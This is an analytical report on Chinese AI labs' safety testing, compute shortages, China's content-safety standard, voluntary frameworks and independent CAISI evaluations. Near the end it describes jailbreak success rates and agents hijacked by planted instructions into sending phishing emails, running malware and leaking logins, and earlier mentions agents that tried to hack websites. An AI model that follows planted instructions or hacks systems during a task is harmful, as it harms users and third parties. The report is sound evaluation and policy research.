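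Graylin doesn't name these people or say how many there were. They may not all have worked at labs, because he also spoke to people close to the regulators.

Graylin came away from the same conversations with a different explanation of why labs test so little. He writes that Chinese labs generally treat safety as a matter of compliance rather than a research priority of their own, and that developers already find the government's rules burdensome. The labs pay little attention to chemical, biological or nuclear misuse and hardly any to the loss of human control over AI.

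These two observations support different explanations. If labs test too little because they lack chips, they should test more when they get more. If they do only what the regulator requires, and resent even that, they will probably use any new chips to train better models or serve more customers.

Both could be true of the same lab. A lab short of chips has to cut something, and it chooses what to cut based on its priorities. Even then, its priorities may matter more than the shortage. Suppose a lab has 1,000 chips and gives 0.5% of them, or five, to safety work. Doubling its supply would raise that to ten, while raising the share to 2% would raise it to 20 without any change in export policy.

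It is also unclear what the speakers meant by cutting corners. The law requires content-safety testing, and according to Graylin, labs do little severe-risk testing anyway. The speakers most plausibly meant shallower testing, with fewer and shorter attempts, or less research on safety training. This is a guess, though it would fit the cost figures.

Graylin calls the compute shortage a managed condition, not a crisis. Labs have reorganised around it, and it now also takes up engineers' time, because they have to adapt models to Chinese chips. This could affect safety in a way that counting chips wouldn't show, though nobody made this argument to Graylin. An engineer who spends a month getting a model to run on Huawei's Ascend chips can't spend that month testing it.

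His co-author Paul Triolo attended the same conference and came away more hopeful. He describes a growing network of Chinese institutions that test AI models, led on the technical side by the Shanghai AI Laboratory, a government-backed institute that also trains its own models. The obstacles he lists are institutional. The laboratory seems to have no legal power to make a company submit a model before release, and it would be judging its own competitors. He doesn't mention a lack of chips as an obstacle to testing.

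### What executives say about the shortage

Leaders of Chinese labs discuss the chip shortage on the record. On 10 January 2026, Tsinghua University and Zhipu hosted a summit in Beijing called AGI-Next, with speakers from Zhipu, Moonshot, Alibaba and Tencent, according to ChinaTalk's *The All-Star Chinese AI Conversation of 2026* (2026). Lin Junyang, the technical lead for Alibaba's Qwen models, said that American labs had 10 to 100 times as much compute as Chinese ones. He said the American labs could use it for next-generation research, while Chinese companies were "stretched to the limit" by daily demand, which took up the vast majority of their chips.

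This is probably the most useful public statement for the argument that scarcity hurts safety, although Lin didn't make that argument. If serving customers takes nearly all of a company's compute, all its research has to share the rest. A company that can't spare chips for research that would improve its next model will find it even harder to spare them for safety research, which few customers will notice. Lin's complaint is also striking because Alibaba has far more compute than most Chinese developers. But he said next-generation research was losing out, and eWeek's *Chinese Tech Leaders Temper Expectations in Global AI Race* (2026), which quotes him, doesn't mention safety.

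Other speakers thought chips were only part of the problem. Tang Jie of Zhipu, who gave his warning about a widening gap there, also thought young Chinese researchers could achieve more if they were under less pressure to keep delivering products. Yao Shunyu, a former OpenAI researcher who is now Tencent's chief AI scientist, said Chinese teams were expert at getting the most out of a few processors but unwilling to take the risks that a new approach requires. According to eWeek, he wanted companies to put more resources into basic research and fewer into deployment.

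Complaints about chips were common well before 2026. Liang Wenfeng, DeepSeek's founder, told the Chinese business outlet Waves in 2024 that the company's problem was the embargo on advanced chips and had never been money.

Tencent's statements are especially useful because the company has described its chip supply to investors several times. BusinessLIVE's *Tencent has Nvidia AI chip stockpile but is now looking local* (2023) covers the first major tightening of the controls, and CNA's *Chinese tech firms fear AI hits from US curbs after Nvidia fallout* covers the November 2026 rule on remote access. The Straits Times' *Tencent says new US chip curbs won't hurt cloud revenue* and *Tencent*, from the Russian trade publication ServerNews, report what the company said in 2025.

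| Date | Tencent on its chip supply | What it said would suffer |
|---|---|---|
| November 2023 | Enough Nvidia chips for at least "a couple more generations" of its Hunyuan model | Renting chips to cloud customers |
| 2025 | Enough to train models for several years | Growth of the cloud business, because Tencent kept chips for its own use |
| November 2026 | Less advanced compute, but Chinese chips should be enough for inference | The training schedule of its next model |

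In 2023 Martin Lau, Tencent's president, said the company would try to move inference to weaker chips and keep most of its best ones for training. Three years later, James Mitchell, the chief strategy officer, told analysts that Tencent's more efficient models could run on a "surprisingly limited number" of Chinese chips. Since most testing is inference, Tencent should still have the hardware to test its models under the new rule.

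The amounts involved support this. Lau said that the 10 million users of WorkBuddy, Tencent's AI agent, consume more than 100 trillion tokens a day, ServerNews reports. The 480 cyber attempts in the cost estimate, at the limit of 50 million tokens each, would use at most

480 × 50 million = 24 billion tokens.

That is 0.024% of a day's WorkBuddy traffic, or about 21 seconds' worth. The comparison is rough because tokens take different amounts of compute on different models, but a company operating at this scale would not notice the tests on its servers.

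No Tencent executive mentions safety in any of these reports. This is weak evidence that safety work was unharmed, because analysts on an earnings call ask about revenue and costs, and no executive would volunteer that the company had dropped a test. Executives also have a reason to reassure investors, which makes Lau's admission that the 2026 rule would delay training more believable.

### What visitors heard in the spring

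In late April and early May 2026, a group of American and British writers and researchers toured the main Chinese labs. Several of them published accounts, and most describe severe shortages. Understanding AI made the shortage its main lesson from the trip. The visitors travelled together and sat in many of the same meetings, so their agreement is weaker evidence than four independent accounts would be.

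Nathan Lambert, who builds language models at the American research institute Ai2, describes "desperation for more Nvidia chips" in Interconnects' *Notes from inside China's AI labs*. He writes that the lack of them limited everyone's progress, although researchers spoke well of Huawei's chips for inference. When he asked about the long-term social risks of AI, few researchers had developed views, and most saw their job as building the best possible model. Lambert attributes this to their education and to a system that doesn't encourage debate about how society should change.

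An anonymous newsletter reader who said they worked at one of the labs replied to Lambert, criticising the engineering culture he admired. The commenter wrote that building superintelligence requires people mature enough to take responsibility for it, but that a pure engineering mindset and power often overwhelm these wider concerns. Nobody has verified the comment, but the apparent insider criticises how labs think about responsibility and does not blame chips.

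*Eight Days in China* (White, 2026) gives a more favourable account. Matt White, an executive at the Linux Foundation, which supports open-source software, reports that most major labs had safety researchers on staff and that their work was genuine. They focused on content moderation, regulatory compliance and preventing misuse. He attributes the difference from American labs to priorities, regulatory pressure and perhaps a reluctance to work on problems that haven't appeared yet. He discusses the compute shortage at length elsewhere, but as a reason for efficient model designs and training abroad, not for this difference.

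An engineer at Zhipu, a blacklisted lab, told White that he had a whole month before each release to make sure that two widely used programs for running models would support the new one from the first day. The round of automated safety tests estimated earlier would take a little over five days on 160 H100s. If the finished model is available for most of that month, Zhipu has time to test it without delaying the launch. But the engineer may start while the model is still in training, which would leave the testers less time.

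The shortage may affect safety research more at universities than at companies. White found that even leading universities such as Tsinghua lacked the compute for deep experimental work and relied on partnerships with companies. Universities produce most of China's AI safety research, according to The Cognitive Revolution's *Nathan Goes to China* (2026), a podcast episode about a separate trip in July. The field has still grown. A database kept by Concordia AI, a Beijing safety organisation, shows Chinese AI safety papers rising from a couple a month in 2023 to 50 or 60 a month by mid-2026. But the shortage may steer researchers toward questions they can study on small models.

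### The remark at Moonshot

China Chatbot's *Notes from a Trip to China's AI Labs*, by a member of the same spring group, reports the only remark that links chips to safety work at a named lab. Technicians at Moonshot argued that AI safety research was "overrated" and that, because of the company's compute constraints, they had little need to study the dangers of superintelligence in their models.

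The remark could mean that Moonshot had no chips to spare for such research. It could also mean that a company with so few chips wasn't going to build a superintelligence, so studying the dangers would be a waste of time. "Little need" fits the second reading better. On that reading, the shortage reduces safety research because it makes the technicians feel safe, not because it takes away their resources.

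That confidence would be risky even if they were right about superintelligence, because a model can help with a cyberattack long before it reaches that level. The traces of Blackwell chips in Moonshot's later models also suggest the company may have been less constrained than its technicians thought.

The same visitor found what he called "deal-with-it-later pragmatism" at every lab on the tour, including those with plenty of compute. If well-supplied labs put off long-term safety work as readily as Moonshot did, a compute shortage can't fully explain the delay. China Chatbot also describes commercial pressure to release AI agents as quickly as possible, which points to competition as a cause.

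Labs worked on dangers that affected their products. One developer said the hardest part of training the company's agents was stopping them from hacking websites. The team had built its own internal safety framework, drawing on work by METR. The lab has a commercial reason to fix this problem even when chips are scarce, because an agent that hacks websites immediately causes trouble for customers, whereas a model that can explain how to make a pathogen does not.

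### Big companies and start-ups

Nathan Labenz, who hosts the podcast The Cognitive Revolution, spent two weeks in China in July. He doesn't name anyone he met. He says he paid for his own flights and hotels and accepted only about half a dozen meals from his hosts. Anthropic, which favours strict chip controls, sponsors the podcast.

Labenz's general impression was that large, established companies did more safety work than start-ups. The shortage explanation predicts this, because the start-ups have less compute, but he could not settle on a cause. The large companies may be able to afford the work, or they may have more to lose if they anger the government. They are also older institutions with more careful habits, especially where money is involved, while the start-ups are racing to catch up and stay relevant.

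He suspects that some start-ups have another reason for doing less. By the time their models reach a given level of ability, American models have been there for a while, and if nothing terrible has happened, the start-ups may conclude that their own model is safe to release too. Labenz compares this to Meta's attitude when it published the weights of its Llama models, and thinks events have so far proved Meta right. The reasoning is weaker for open weights, since the American models that came first were mostly closed and their developers could still tighten the safeguards.

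Leaders of one large technology company insisted to Labenz that they cared about catastrophic risks, and said they had an AI agent that sent them a daily report on the American safety debate. They were speaking to foreign visitors and offered no test results, so their statements are mainly evidence that the company wants foreigners to believe it cares.

### Can interested witnesses be right?

Graylin's contacts stood to benefit from what they told him. They most often asked for Washington to take Chinese firms off its sanctions and export-control lists, and Alibaba and Tencent were lobbying against their own listings. A promise to test more in exchange for chips presents a commercial request as a public benefit. Graylin himself favours removing a few companies from the lists as a trial, though he also sets out the case against it.

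The claim could still be true. People who want more chips often know best what effects a shortage has, and the budget model showed how the argument could hold in theory. American companies have interests too, so it would be inconsistent to judge Anthropic's case for export controls on its merits but dismiss the Chinese labs' case against them as lobbying.

People rarely invent things that make them look bad, so some of the remarks deserve somewhat more trust than the claim that more chips would mean more testing. Technicians called safety research overrated in front of foreign guests whom the labs wanted to impress, and developers complained about safety rules. These remarks suggest that labs give severe risks a low priority. However, an employee in China may find it prudent to say that the company simply follows the government's rules, even if it does more than they require.

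The complaint about testing is also much vaguer than the complaints about other work. Lin said that daily demand was crowding out next-generation research, and Tencent specifically mentioned its cloud rentals and its next model. No one in these accounts identifies a safety test that a lab dropped or shortened, or a safety team that was refused chips.

Fear could explain some of this vagueness. An employee who described a skipped test might lose their job or bring regulators to the company. Anonymity might not protect them, because few people would know the details. But anonymous sources do sometimes discuss testing at particular labs, and one has said that DeepSeek tests its models for severe risks. The lack of even one example therefore counts modestly against the claim that such cuts are common.

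White says that most major labs employ safety researchers, who are best placed to give an example, but none of these accounts quotes a named safety researcher on how much compute they get. The visitors don't cite a survey of Chinese developers on the question either. A useful survey would ask safety teams how many chip-hours they requested and received for their last release, and whether those amounts changed when the company's chip supply did. If safety teams at well-supplied labs also lacked compute, the problem would lie with their managers' priorities and not with the export controls.

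## What Chinese labs must test, and what they disclose

Staff at Chinese labs speak about safety testing in general terms, but Chinese law is more specific. Its technical standard sets out how many questions a company should ask its model and how many bad answers are allowed. It is harder to establish what labs do beyond the legal minimum, because the evidence is mostly promises they have signed and what they choose to publish.

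### When a lab needs a security assessment

The Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, and six other government bodies issued the basic rules in July 2023. AGORA, a database of AI laws, has the English text under the title *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023). The rules cover services that generate text, images, audio or video for the public in mainland China, including those that other companies access through a programming interface.

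Article 17 also requires providers of services with "public opinion properties or the capacity for social mobilization" to carry out a security assessment and file details of their algorithms. The quoted phrase is vague, but it surely covers a chatbot that discusses anything with millions of people. An earlier draft required an assessment for every generative AI service offered to the public, according to the Library of Congress (2023).

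The company does much of the assessment itself. It runs the tests, writes a report and submits it with its filing, as AGORA's *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services (Technical Documentation)* sets out. Regulators can then inspect the service and ask the company to explain its training data and algorithms. Penalties range from a warning to an order suspending the service, so a company that ignores the rules risks losing its Chinese users.

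The 2023 measures also encourage companies to adopt "safe and reliable chips", which probably means chips that the US government cannot cut off. The technical document of February 2024, translated by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology as *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2024), went further. Its supply-chain clause required a security assessment of the hardware and software underneath a model. A lab that depends on Nvidia may therefore have to explain that dependence to its own government in the same file as its safety tests.

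### The 31 risks

A national standard that took effect on 1 November 2025 gives the details. CSET's *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025) translates it in full. The standard is formally a recommendation, but regulators use it for filing and testing, so a lab that wants its filing accepted has good reason to follow it. DeepSeek, MiniMax and Alibaba's cloud business helped draft it, along with dozens of other companies, universities and state bodies.

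The standard lists 31 risks in five groups, and a lab must write test questions for each risk:

| Group | Risks | Examples | Minimum questions per risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Violations of "socialist core values" | 8 | Subversion, separatism, terrorism, pornography, false information | 50 |
| Discrimination | 9 | Ethnicity, belief, gender, age, health | 50 |
| Commercial violations | 5 | Copyright, trade secrets, unfair competition | 20 |
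| Violations of other people's rights | 7 | Health, reputation, privacy | 20 |
| Failures in sensitive services | 2 | Inaccurate or useless answers in medicine or finance | 20 |

These minimums add up to

17 × 50 + 14 × 20 = 1,130 questions.

A lab's question bank must contain at least 2,000 questions. The rules allocate 1,130 of these to specific topics, and three quarters of those concern politics, public morals or discrimination. The lab decides how to distribute the remaining 870 or more.

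### How a lab runs the tests

The work starts long before there is a finished model:

1. The lab samples each source of training data and rejects any source in which more than 5% of the content is illegal or "unhealthy".
2. It filters all the data it has collected. People then check at least 4,000 items of each type, such as text or images, and software checks at least 10% of the total. At least 96% of the items checked by hand and 98% of those checked by software must be clean.
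3. It writes the bank of 2,000 questions, plus 500 questions that the model should refuse and 500 that it should answer. It updates all three sets at least once a month.
4. It puts at least 1,000 questions from the main bank to the model and has people judge the answers. It also has software judge the answers to at least 1,000 questions. In both checks, at least 90% of the answers must be free of all 31 risks.
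5. It asks at least 300 questions from each of the other two sets. The model must refuse at least 95% of the questions it should refuse and no more than 5% of those it should answer.
6. It repeats its assessment after every important update to the model.

The questions the model should answer cover China's political system, history and culture, among other subjects, so a lab cannot pass by training its model to refuse anything that sounds Chinese and political.

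The 90% requirement applies to the model's output before any outside filter removes bad answers. A lab therefore has to train the model itself to give acceptable answers, and any weights it publishes will retain part of that training.

The pass mark applies to the average score across all the questions, so a model can pass despite some serious failures. If a bank of 2,000 questions has only the minimum of 20 on a particular risk, a random sample of 1,000 would include about ten of them, and a model could fail all ten and still pass.

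A 90% pass mark would also be far too low for tests of help with weapons. Suppose a model gives a dangerous answer to 10% of such requests, independently each time. Someone who asks ten times gets at least one dangerous answer with a probability of

1 − 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 65%.

### What this work costs in chips

The tests of the model's answers require about 2,600 answers but take very little compute. At a guessed 2,000 tokens each, the answers would total 5.2 million tokens and cost about $2 at DeepSeek-V3.2's output price. People have to judge about 1,600 of them, which at three minutes each would take one person 80 hours, or two weeks. Writing and updating the questions takes longer.

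These tests therefore show that labs will spend staff time on safety if the state insists, but not that they would give up many chips for it.

Filtering the training data is more informative, because it can use a lot of compute. DeepSeek trained V4 on at least 32 trillion tokens. Suppose it checked them with a classifier, a model that sorts text into categories, with a billion parameters. The classifier would perform about 2 billion operations per token. On an H100 that manages 400 trillion operations a second in practice, the job would take

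(32 × 10¹² × 2 × 10⁹) ÷ (400 × 10¹²) = 160 million seconds,

or about 44,000 H100-hours. That is more than twice the 20,000 H100-hours estimated earlier for a round of severe-risk tests. The size of the classifier is a guess, and the standard also accepts keyword lists, which need no accelerators. Labs filter their data for quality anyway, so the law may not add much to the bill. Still, a lab that can afford to run a classifier over all its training data can afford severe-risk tests.

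The standard also requires companies to screen what users type, with keywords, classifiers or other means. Chinese labs therefore must do some live monitoring even when their servers are full. A lab could save compute by relying on keywords, which would weaken the monitoring without breaking the rule.

It is unclear whether labs follow all these requirements, since the standard only describes their duties and companies' filings are not public. The complaints Graylin heard about burdensome rules suggest that labs follow many of them. CSET is less sure about the stricter requirements, which may be hard to enforce given "cutthroat competition" and how quickly Chinese companies replace their models.

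Competition may matter less for required assessments than for voluntary tests. Every Chinese lab with a public chatbot has to repeat its assessment after an important update, so none gains an advantage over a domestic rival by skipping it. A lab that adds two weeks of voluntary tests could fall behind domestic rivals that don't.

### What the law leaves out

None of the 31 risks is about whether a model could help someone build a weapon, carry out a serious cyberattack or act beyond human control. A request for bomb-making instructions might count as terrorism or other illegal content, but the tests only check how the model answers a set of questions, not what it can do with software tools.

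The regulators had considered going further. Zhang, Kodama and colleagues (2025) point out in *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* that the technical document of February 2024 told providers to watch for long-term risks, including models that copy themselves, write malware or help to make biological or chemical weapons. The 31 risks in the final standard do not include these.

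Chinese officials still pay attention to severe risks. The government's AI Safety Governance Framework, which is non-binding guidance, includes weapons of mass destruction and loss of control among its risks. The national emergency plan of February 2025 lists AI security incidents alongside earthquakes and infectious diseases. Officials may have left severe risks out of the compulsory tests because there was no agreed way to measure them, or to avoid slowing companies down. A shortage of AI chips is a less likely reason, since such tests need little compute.

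The law also does not cover models that a company uses only internally, however capable, or services offered only abroad. It probably does not cover much of Zhipu's business either, because a system that serves only a bank's employees is not a service to the public.

The measures regulate services, and releasing open weights for download is not obviously a service. Zhang and colleagues cite an article in *Science*, with co-authors from DeepSeek and Alibaba, that describes exemptions for open-source AI as one of the six pillars of Chinese regulation. The main labs must still assess the public services they run in China, but the standard's tests do not include a version of the model without safeguards.

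### Promises to test for severe risks

Several Chinese companies have promised to do more than the law requires. Zhipu signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at the Seoul AI summit in May 2024, and MiniMax and 01.AI also signed. The twenty signatories, which included OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, agreed to assess the risks of their most advanced models and to set thresholds beyond which a risk would be intolerable. They promised "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if they could not keep its risks below those thresholds.

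They also promised to publish safety frameworks explaining how they would do this. By December 2025 none of the three Chinese signatories had published one, according to Zhang and colleagues, who cite a count by METR. Eight of the twenty companies had broken this promise, including five from outside China.

In December 2024, seventeen Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Alibaba, ByteDance and Baidu, signed another set of commitments, organised by the state-backed AI Industry Alliance. They pledged to assess models before release and to keep testing them afterwards, including through red-teaming. An updated version, released at the World AI Conference in July 2025, added five new signatories. It called for stronger assessment of how people might abuse AI in "frontier fields", which Zhang and colleagues read as a possible reference to catastrophic misuse.

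These pledges are easier to keep than the Seoul ones, because a company that has passed the compulsory content-safety tests can already say that it assessed its model before release. The pledges that Zhang and colleagues quote do not name a dangerous ability to test for or a result that would stop a launch. They are good evidence that companies and the state accept testing as a norm, but weak evidence that anyone tests for severe risks.

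### Who has published a safety framework

The most detailed Chinese framework comes from outside the main commercial labs. The Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI published it in July 2025 as a template for developers to adopt. It covers cyberattacks, biological threats and loss of control, with two levels of warning for each. When a model approaches a "yellow line", the developer should add safeguards and oversight before continuing development. Crossing a "red line" can lead to limits on further development or release.

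For biological risks, one red line is a model that makes it easier to acquire and spread harmful agents. The framework recommends checking this with existing question sets, including LAB-Bench, so a lab would pay only to run them. Under the framework, developers should also predict a model's abilities before training, test it again before release and keep monitoring it afterwards. A small lab could start from this text and skip most of the drafting.

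As of December 2025, twelve companies worldwide had published a framework, but none of the leading Chinese commercial labs had published one of its own. Some of these labs may have internal frameworks, like the one a developer described to visitors in the spring of 2026. More companies may also have published frameworks since the December count.

The missing frameworks count against the theory that a compute shortage explains weak safety practices, because writing one takes hardly any compute. A lab short of chips might hesitate to promise tests that it would later have to run, but the tests need so little compute that this seems a poor reason to write nothing. Some signatories outside China also failed to publish frameworks, which suggests that companies have other reasons to avoid making such commitments.

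### What DeepSeek reports about V4

A new model usually comes with a technical report. American developers often add a "system card", which describes safety tests as well as abilities. DeepSeek's (2026) report on the V4 preview describes in detail how the company built and evaluated the two models in the series. Its table of contents lists no section on safety, and the evaluation chapters and conclusion report no tests for banned content or dangerous abilities.

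The table lists some of what those chapters cover:

| Subject | What DeepSeek did |
|---|---|
| Competitive programming | 32 attempts at each of 114 contest problems |
| Formal mathematics | Proof attempts with up to 500 uses of software tools |
| Programming with agents | Tasks with up to 500 steps |
| Office work in Chinese | 30 tasks from 13 industries, with people comparing the results blind |
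| Internal programming work | About 200 tasks collected from more than 50 engineers, of which 30 became the test |
| Staff opinion | A survey of 85 developers and researchers who use the model |
| Content safety | None reported |
| Severe risks | None reported |

The programming contests alone took 114 × 32 = 3,648 attempts, more than seven times the 480 cyber attempts in the earlier cost estimate, though a cyber attempt may run much longer. DeepSeek also had annotators judge office documents and engineers supply test problems. It evidently had enough compute and staff to run many evaluations, and it reported mainly on abilities that customers want.

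DeepSeek also has the computer systems to test agents. It built a platform that runs hundreds of thousands of "sandboxes" at once. These are isolated environments where a model can run programs without affecting other machines. A cyber test needs much the same kind of environment, and 480 attempts would occupy less than half a percent of 100,000 sandboxes. The sandboxes run largely on ordinary processors, but DeepSeek would still need accelerators to run the model itself.

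The report also describes how DeepSeek shares scarce hardware among jobs. A scheduler can interrupt any job on the cluster at any time to make room for a more urgent one, and DeepSeek's software saves the interrupted job's work so that it can continue later. Safety tests could therefore run whenever chips were free. A chip shortage would delay them but not necessarily cancel them, and the length of the delay would depend on the priority that managers gave them.

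Other labs also show signs of full servers. DeepSeek left gaps in its comparison tables because the services for Moonshot's Kimi K2.6 and Zhipu's GLM-5.1 were too overloaded to respond. In another test, OpenAI's GPT-5.4 failed on many queries, so US services can be overloaded or unreliable too.

DeepSeek almost certainly ran the legally required content-safety tests on V4, since it offers a chatbot to the Chinese public and helped write the standard. The evaluation chapters don't include those tests either, so DeepSeek evidently leaves some safety work out of its reports. The absence of severe-risk results is therefore only weak evidence that it ran no severe-risk tests.

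### Published, unpublished and unknown tests

In September 2025, DeepSeek published a safety report on its R1 model in the supplementary material of a paper in *Nature*. The report covered public safety benchmarks, DeepSeek's own set of test questions, answers in many languages, and attempts to trick the model into harmful replies. DeepSeek rated R1's own safety as moderate and said that adding a filtering system made it much better. People who download the weights do not get that system unless they build it themselves.

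The *Nature* report mostly covered whether R1 refuses harmful requests, and much less the most harm it could do if it complied. It came out eight months after DeepSeek released R1's weights. At the end of 2025, DeepSeek released V3.2 with open weights and no documented safety testing.

Chinese labs may have tested for severe risks in private. Zhang and colleagues cite a 2025 *South China Morning Post* article in which Vincent Chow reported that DeepSeek had evaluated its models for frontier risks, including the ability to copy themselves and carry out cyberattacks, but had not disclosed the results. The article's headline attributes the claim to a single source.

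The claim is plausible, since such tests are cheap for a company of DeepSeek's size. But it deserves some scepticism, because the source is unnamed and praises the company's safety work. An evaluation of cyberattack ability could mean anything from a few dozen questions about hacking to a month of work on a cyber range. Without the results, outsiders cannot tell how hard the testers tried or whether a bad result would have stopped a release.

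DeepSeek's known and possible testing looks like this:

| Tests | State | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Refusals and jailbreaks, R1 | Published | Paper in *Nature* |
| Content safety, V4 | Almost certainly run, unpublished | Chinese law and DeepSeek's public chatbot |
| Self-replication and cyberattacks, models unspecified | Reportedly run, unpublished | One anonymous source |
| Severe risks, V3.2 and V4 | Unknown | No results in the reports on these models |

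No row is marked "not tested", because a missing result cannot establish that no test was run. That would take an admission from the company or an employee's description of a launch without tests. The Moonshot technicians who saw little need to study the dangers of superintelligence came closest to such an admission, but they were talking about research in general, not a particular release.

DeepSeek's practices may not be typical of Chinese labs. Concordia AI surveyed thirteen Chinese developers and found that three had published results of risk evaluations, according to Zhang and colleagues. The other ten may have tested privately or not at all. Zhang and colleagues also cite a comparison of more than 40 American and Chinese policy documents, which found that American labs define and test for dangerous abilities, while Chinese labs acknowledge the practice but have not adopted it systematically.

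Whether a chip shortage could explain why ten developers published no results depends on whether they ran tests. If they did, they had enough compute for the tests, and writing up the results would have required no more. If they did not, a shortage could be the reason, but so could any of the other explanations.

### Reasons to keep quiet

The simplest reason a Chinese lab might not publish its test results is that it doesn't have to. The law requires it to satisfy the regulator, which receives the assessment report in private. Officials who handle these reports must keep commercial secrets confidential. A company used to this system may see little point in publishing what the regulator has already accepted.

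By contrast, a California law in force since 1 January 2026 requires large developers to publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risks. Legal requirements cannot explain the whole difference between the countries, because Anthropic published its first framework in 2023, before anyone required it.

*Nature* may have influenced what DeepSeek disclosed about R1, because a journal's reviewers can ask for safety results before they approve a paper. A company that posts its own report decides alone what to include. DeepSeek's more recent reports seem written for engineers choosing a model. These readers want to know whether V4 can fix their software, and few would choose it because its report had a chapter on bioweapons.

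Publishing bad results could also hurt a lab. If it reported that its open model gave useful help with malware, customers might leave, Chinese regulators might intervene, and American officials could cite the report to argue for tighter chip controls. Publishing good results is less risky, but if a lab publishes only those, it will eventually attract attention when it stops publishing.

Labs have good reason to withhold some details of their safety tests. A full account of which questions about viruses a model answers well would help someone planning to misuse the model. But a lab can still say which risks it tested, how long it spent testing and whether the model crossed a threshold.

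These reasons are mostly inferences from the companies' situation, since the labs have said little about why they don't publish. But each would apply equally to a lab with all the chips it wanted.

### A proposal to make severe-risk tests compulsory

Zhang and colleagues want China to require its labs to write safety frameworks and test for catastrophic risks, which they have so far done only voluntarily, if at all. Both requirements would be added to the existing filing system, under which companies already submit documents and test results. Each framework would set out several danger thresholds above the model's current abilities and the safeguards the company would add at each one. Regulators could set the thresholds themselves or leave them to the companies, as California does. For the tests, labs could use, for example, the Shanghai AI Laboratory's suite.

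The proposal fits what Chinese leaders say they want. In April 2025, President Xi called for systems of "technical monitoring, early risk warning and emergency response" for AI. Chinese emergency law covers prevention and monitoring as well as disaster response, and Zhang and colleagues argue that frameworks would serve those first two stages. They also cite the recent history of voluntary frameworks as a reason to pass a law. In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its promise to pause development if its safety measures were inadequate.

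They acknowledge several weaknesses. A framework helps mainly with dangers that people can foresee and measure. Its value depends on good tests and on companies doing what they wrote, and a company that assesses itself may report too little. Government tests could become rigid. A severe-risk test could also turn into another question bank with a pass mark, which labs would learn to meet without learning much about their models. The requirement would need to cover published weights, or a lab could release a model for download without running the tests.

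Compute should not be a serious obstacle to testing for large companies, but a start-up with one spare server could need more than a hundred days for a full round of tests. A strict testing rule might therefore delay its launches unless it borrowed chips. The 2023 measures already encourage sharing computing resources, and a state laboratory could run the tests for small companies.

If testing were compulsory, Moonshot would also no longer lose ground to other Chinese labs, such as Zhipu, by spending an extra week on it, because they would have to do the same. All of them could still lose time to American companies, which is probably the strongest objection they would raise with Chinese officials.

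Such a rule would help show whether the chip shortage explains weak testing. If labs began running severe-risk tests soon after the rule took effect, with no more chips than before, the shortage was probably not what had stopped them. If they asked for exemptions and could show that their servers were full, the evidence that the shortage limits testing would be much stronger than it is now.

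## What independent tests of released models show

Outsiders rarely learn which tests a lab ran before releasing a model, but they can test the released model themselves. If its weights are open, they don't need the lab's permission. If a jailbreak that has been public for years works on the model, the developer either didn't check for it or released the model anyway.

Capability tests measure what a model could do for an attacker, such as breaking into a network, while safeguard tests measure whether it refuses to help. The safeguard results are the better guide to a lab's safety work, since a model may be harmless only because it is weak.

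### DeepSeek's models in 2025

In September 2025 CAISI, part of the standards agency NIST, published a comparison of three DeepSeek models (R1, its update R1-0528, and V3.1) with four American ones: OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and gpt-oss, and Anthropic's Opus 4. The comparison used 19 benchmarks, some public and some CAISI's own. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* gives the main safety results.

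R1-0528, the most secure of the three DeepSeek models, answered 94% of overtly malicious requests when testers used a common jailbreak (a prompt written to get around a model's refusals), compared with 8% for the American models. CAISI also planted malicious instructions in material that the models read while working as agents. Agents built on R1-0528 were 12 times as likely to follow these instructions as agents built on leading American models. In a simulated environment, hijacked agents sent phishing emails, ran malware and leaked login details.

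Open weights alone probably don't explain the gap, because gpt-oss has open weights too. If the 8% is a simple average of all four American models, gpt-oss answered at most

4 × 8% = 32%

of the requests, and that assumes the other three refused everything. OpenAI evidently found it possible to publish weights and still make the model much harder to talk round than R1-0528.

CAISI ran the downloaded weights on its own machines, as TechRepublic notes in *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers*. The results therefore don't reflect any filter DeepSeek uses in its own chatbot.

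The DeepSeek models also repeated inaccurate or misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives four times as often as the American ones. Some of this may come from their training data, but it is also consistent with DeepSeek having worked on the political topics Chinese law covers and much less on cybercrime.

### American and British tests in 2026

CAISI's next evaluations were mostly about capability. It found that Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking was the most capable Chinese model when it was released in November 2025. In April 2026, CAISI tested DeepSeek V4 Pro on nine benchmarks and published results on ability and cost, but none on safeguards. V4 appeared to lag by about two months on the benchmarks DeepSeek chose, but CAISI estimated a lag of eight months. A lab can make its model look better by choosing the benchmarks, and the same would apply to any safety results it published.

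CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) has much more on safeguards. It compares GLM-5.2, which Zhipu released with open weights on 16 June, with OpenAI's GPT-5.5, DeepSeek V4, Kimi K2.6 and several versions of Anthropic's Opus.

| Test | Method | Result for GLM-5.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Malicious cyber requests | 30 requests with an openly harmful purpose, asked plainly and with the most effective of 30 public jailbreaks | Refused most, with or without a jailbreak |
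| Building software exploits as an agent | 10 tasks of up to 300 messages, with no openly harmful purpose | Never refused |
| Sensitive biology questions | A private set, scored for willingness and detail but not accuracy | Answered less often than other Chinese models, but much more often than American ones |
| Known hijacking attacks | 31 public attacks, planted in emails, calendar entries and documents | Never hijacked |
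| Adaptive hijacking attacks | Software that keeps searching for a better attack | Held out longer than other open-weight models, but not as long as closed American ones |

Some of these samples are small. A model that refused a quarter of exploit tasks would still refuse none of ten about 6% of the time (0.75¹⁰ ≈ 0.056). But it is fairly safe to conclude that GLM-5.2 seldom refuses this kind of work. People write exploits (programs that take advantage of software flaws) for defence as well as attack, so Zhipu may have decided to allow it.

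CAISI tested the American models with the filters their developers normally run, and the Chinese models without any added filters. It chose this set-up to match what users get, since Anthropic's customers get its filters and people who download GLM-5.2 get no added ones. Part of the American models' advantage may therefore come from filters on the developers' servers rather than from better training.

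Zhipu reported no results of its own for safeguards, hijacking or cyber capability, according to CAISI.

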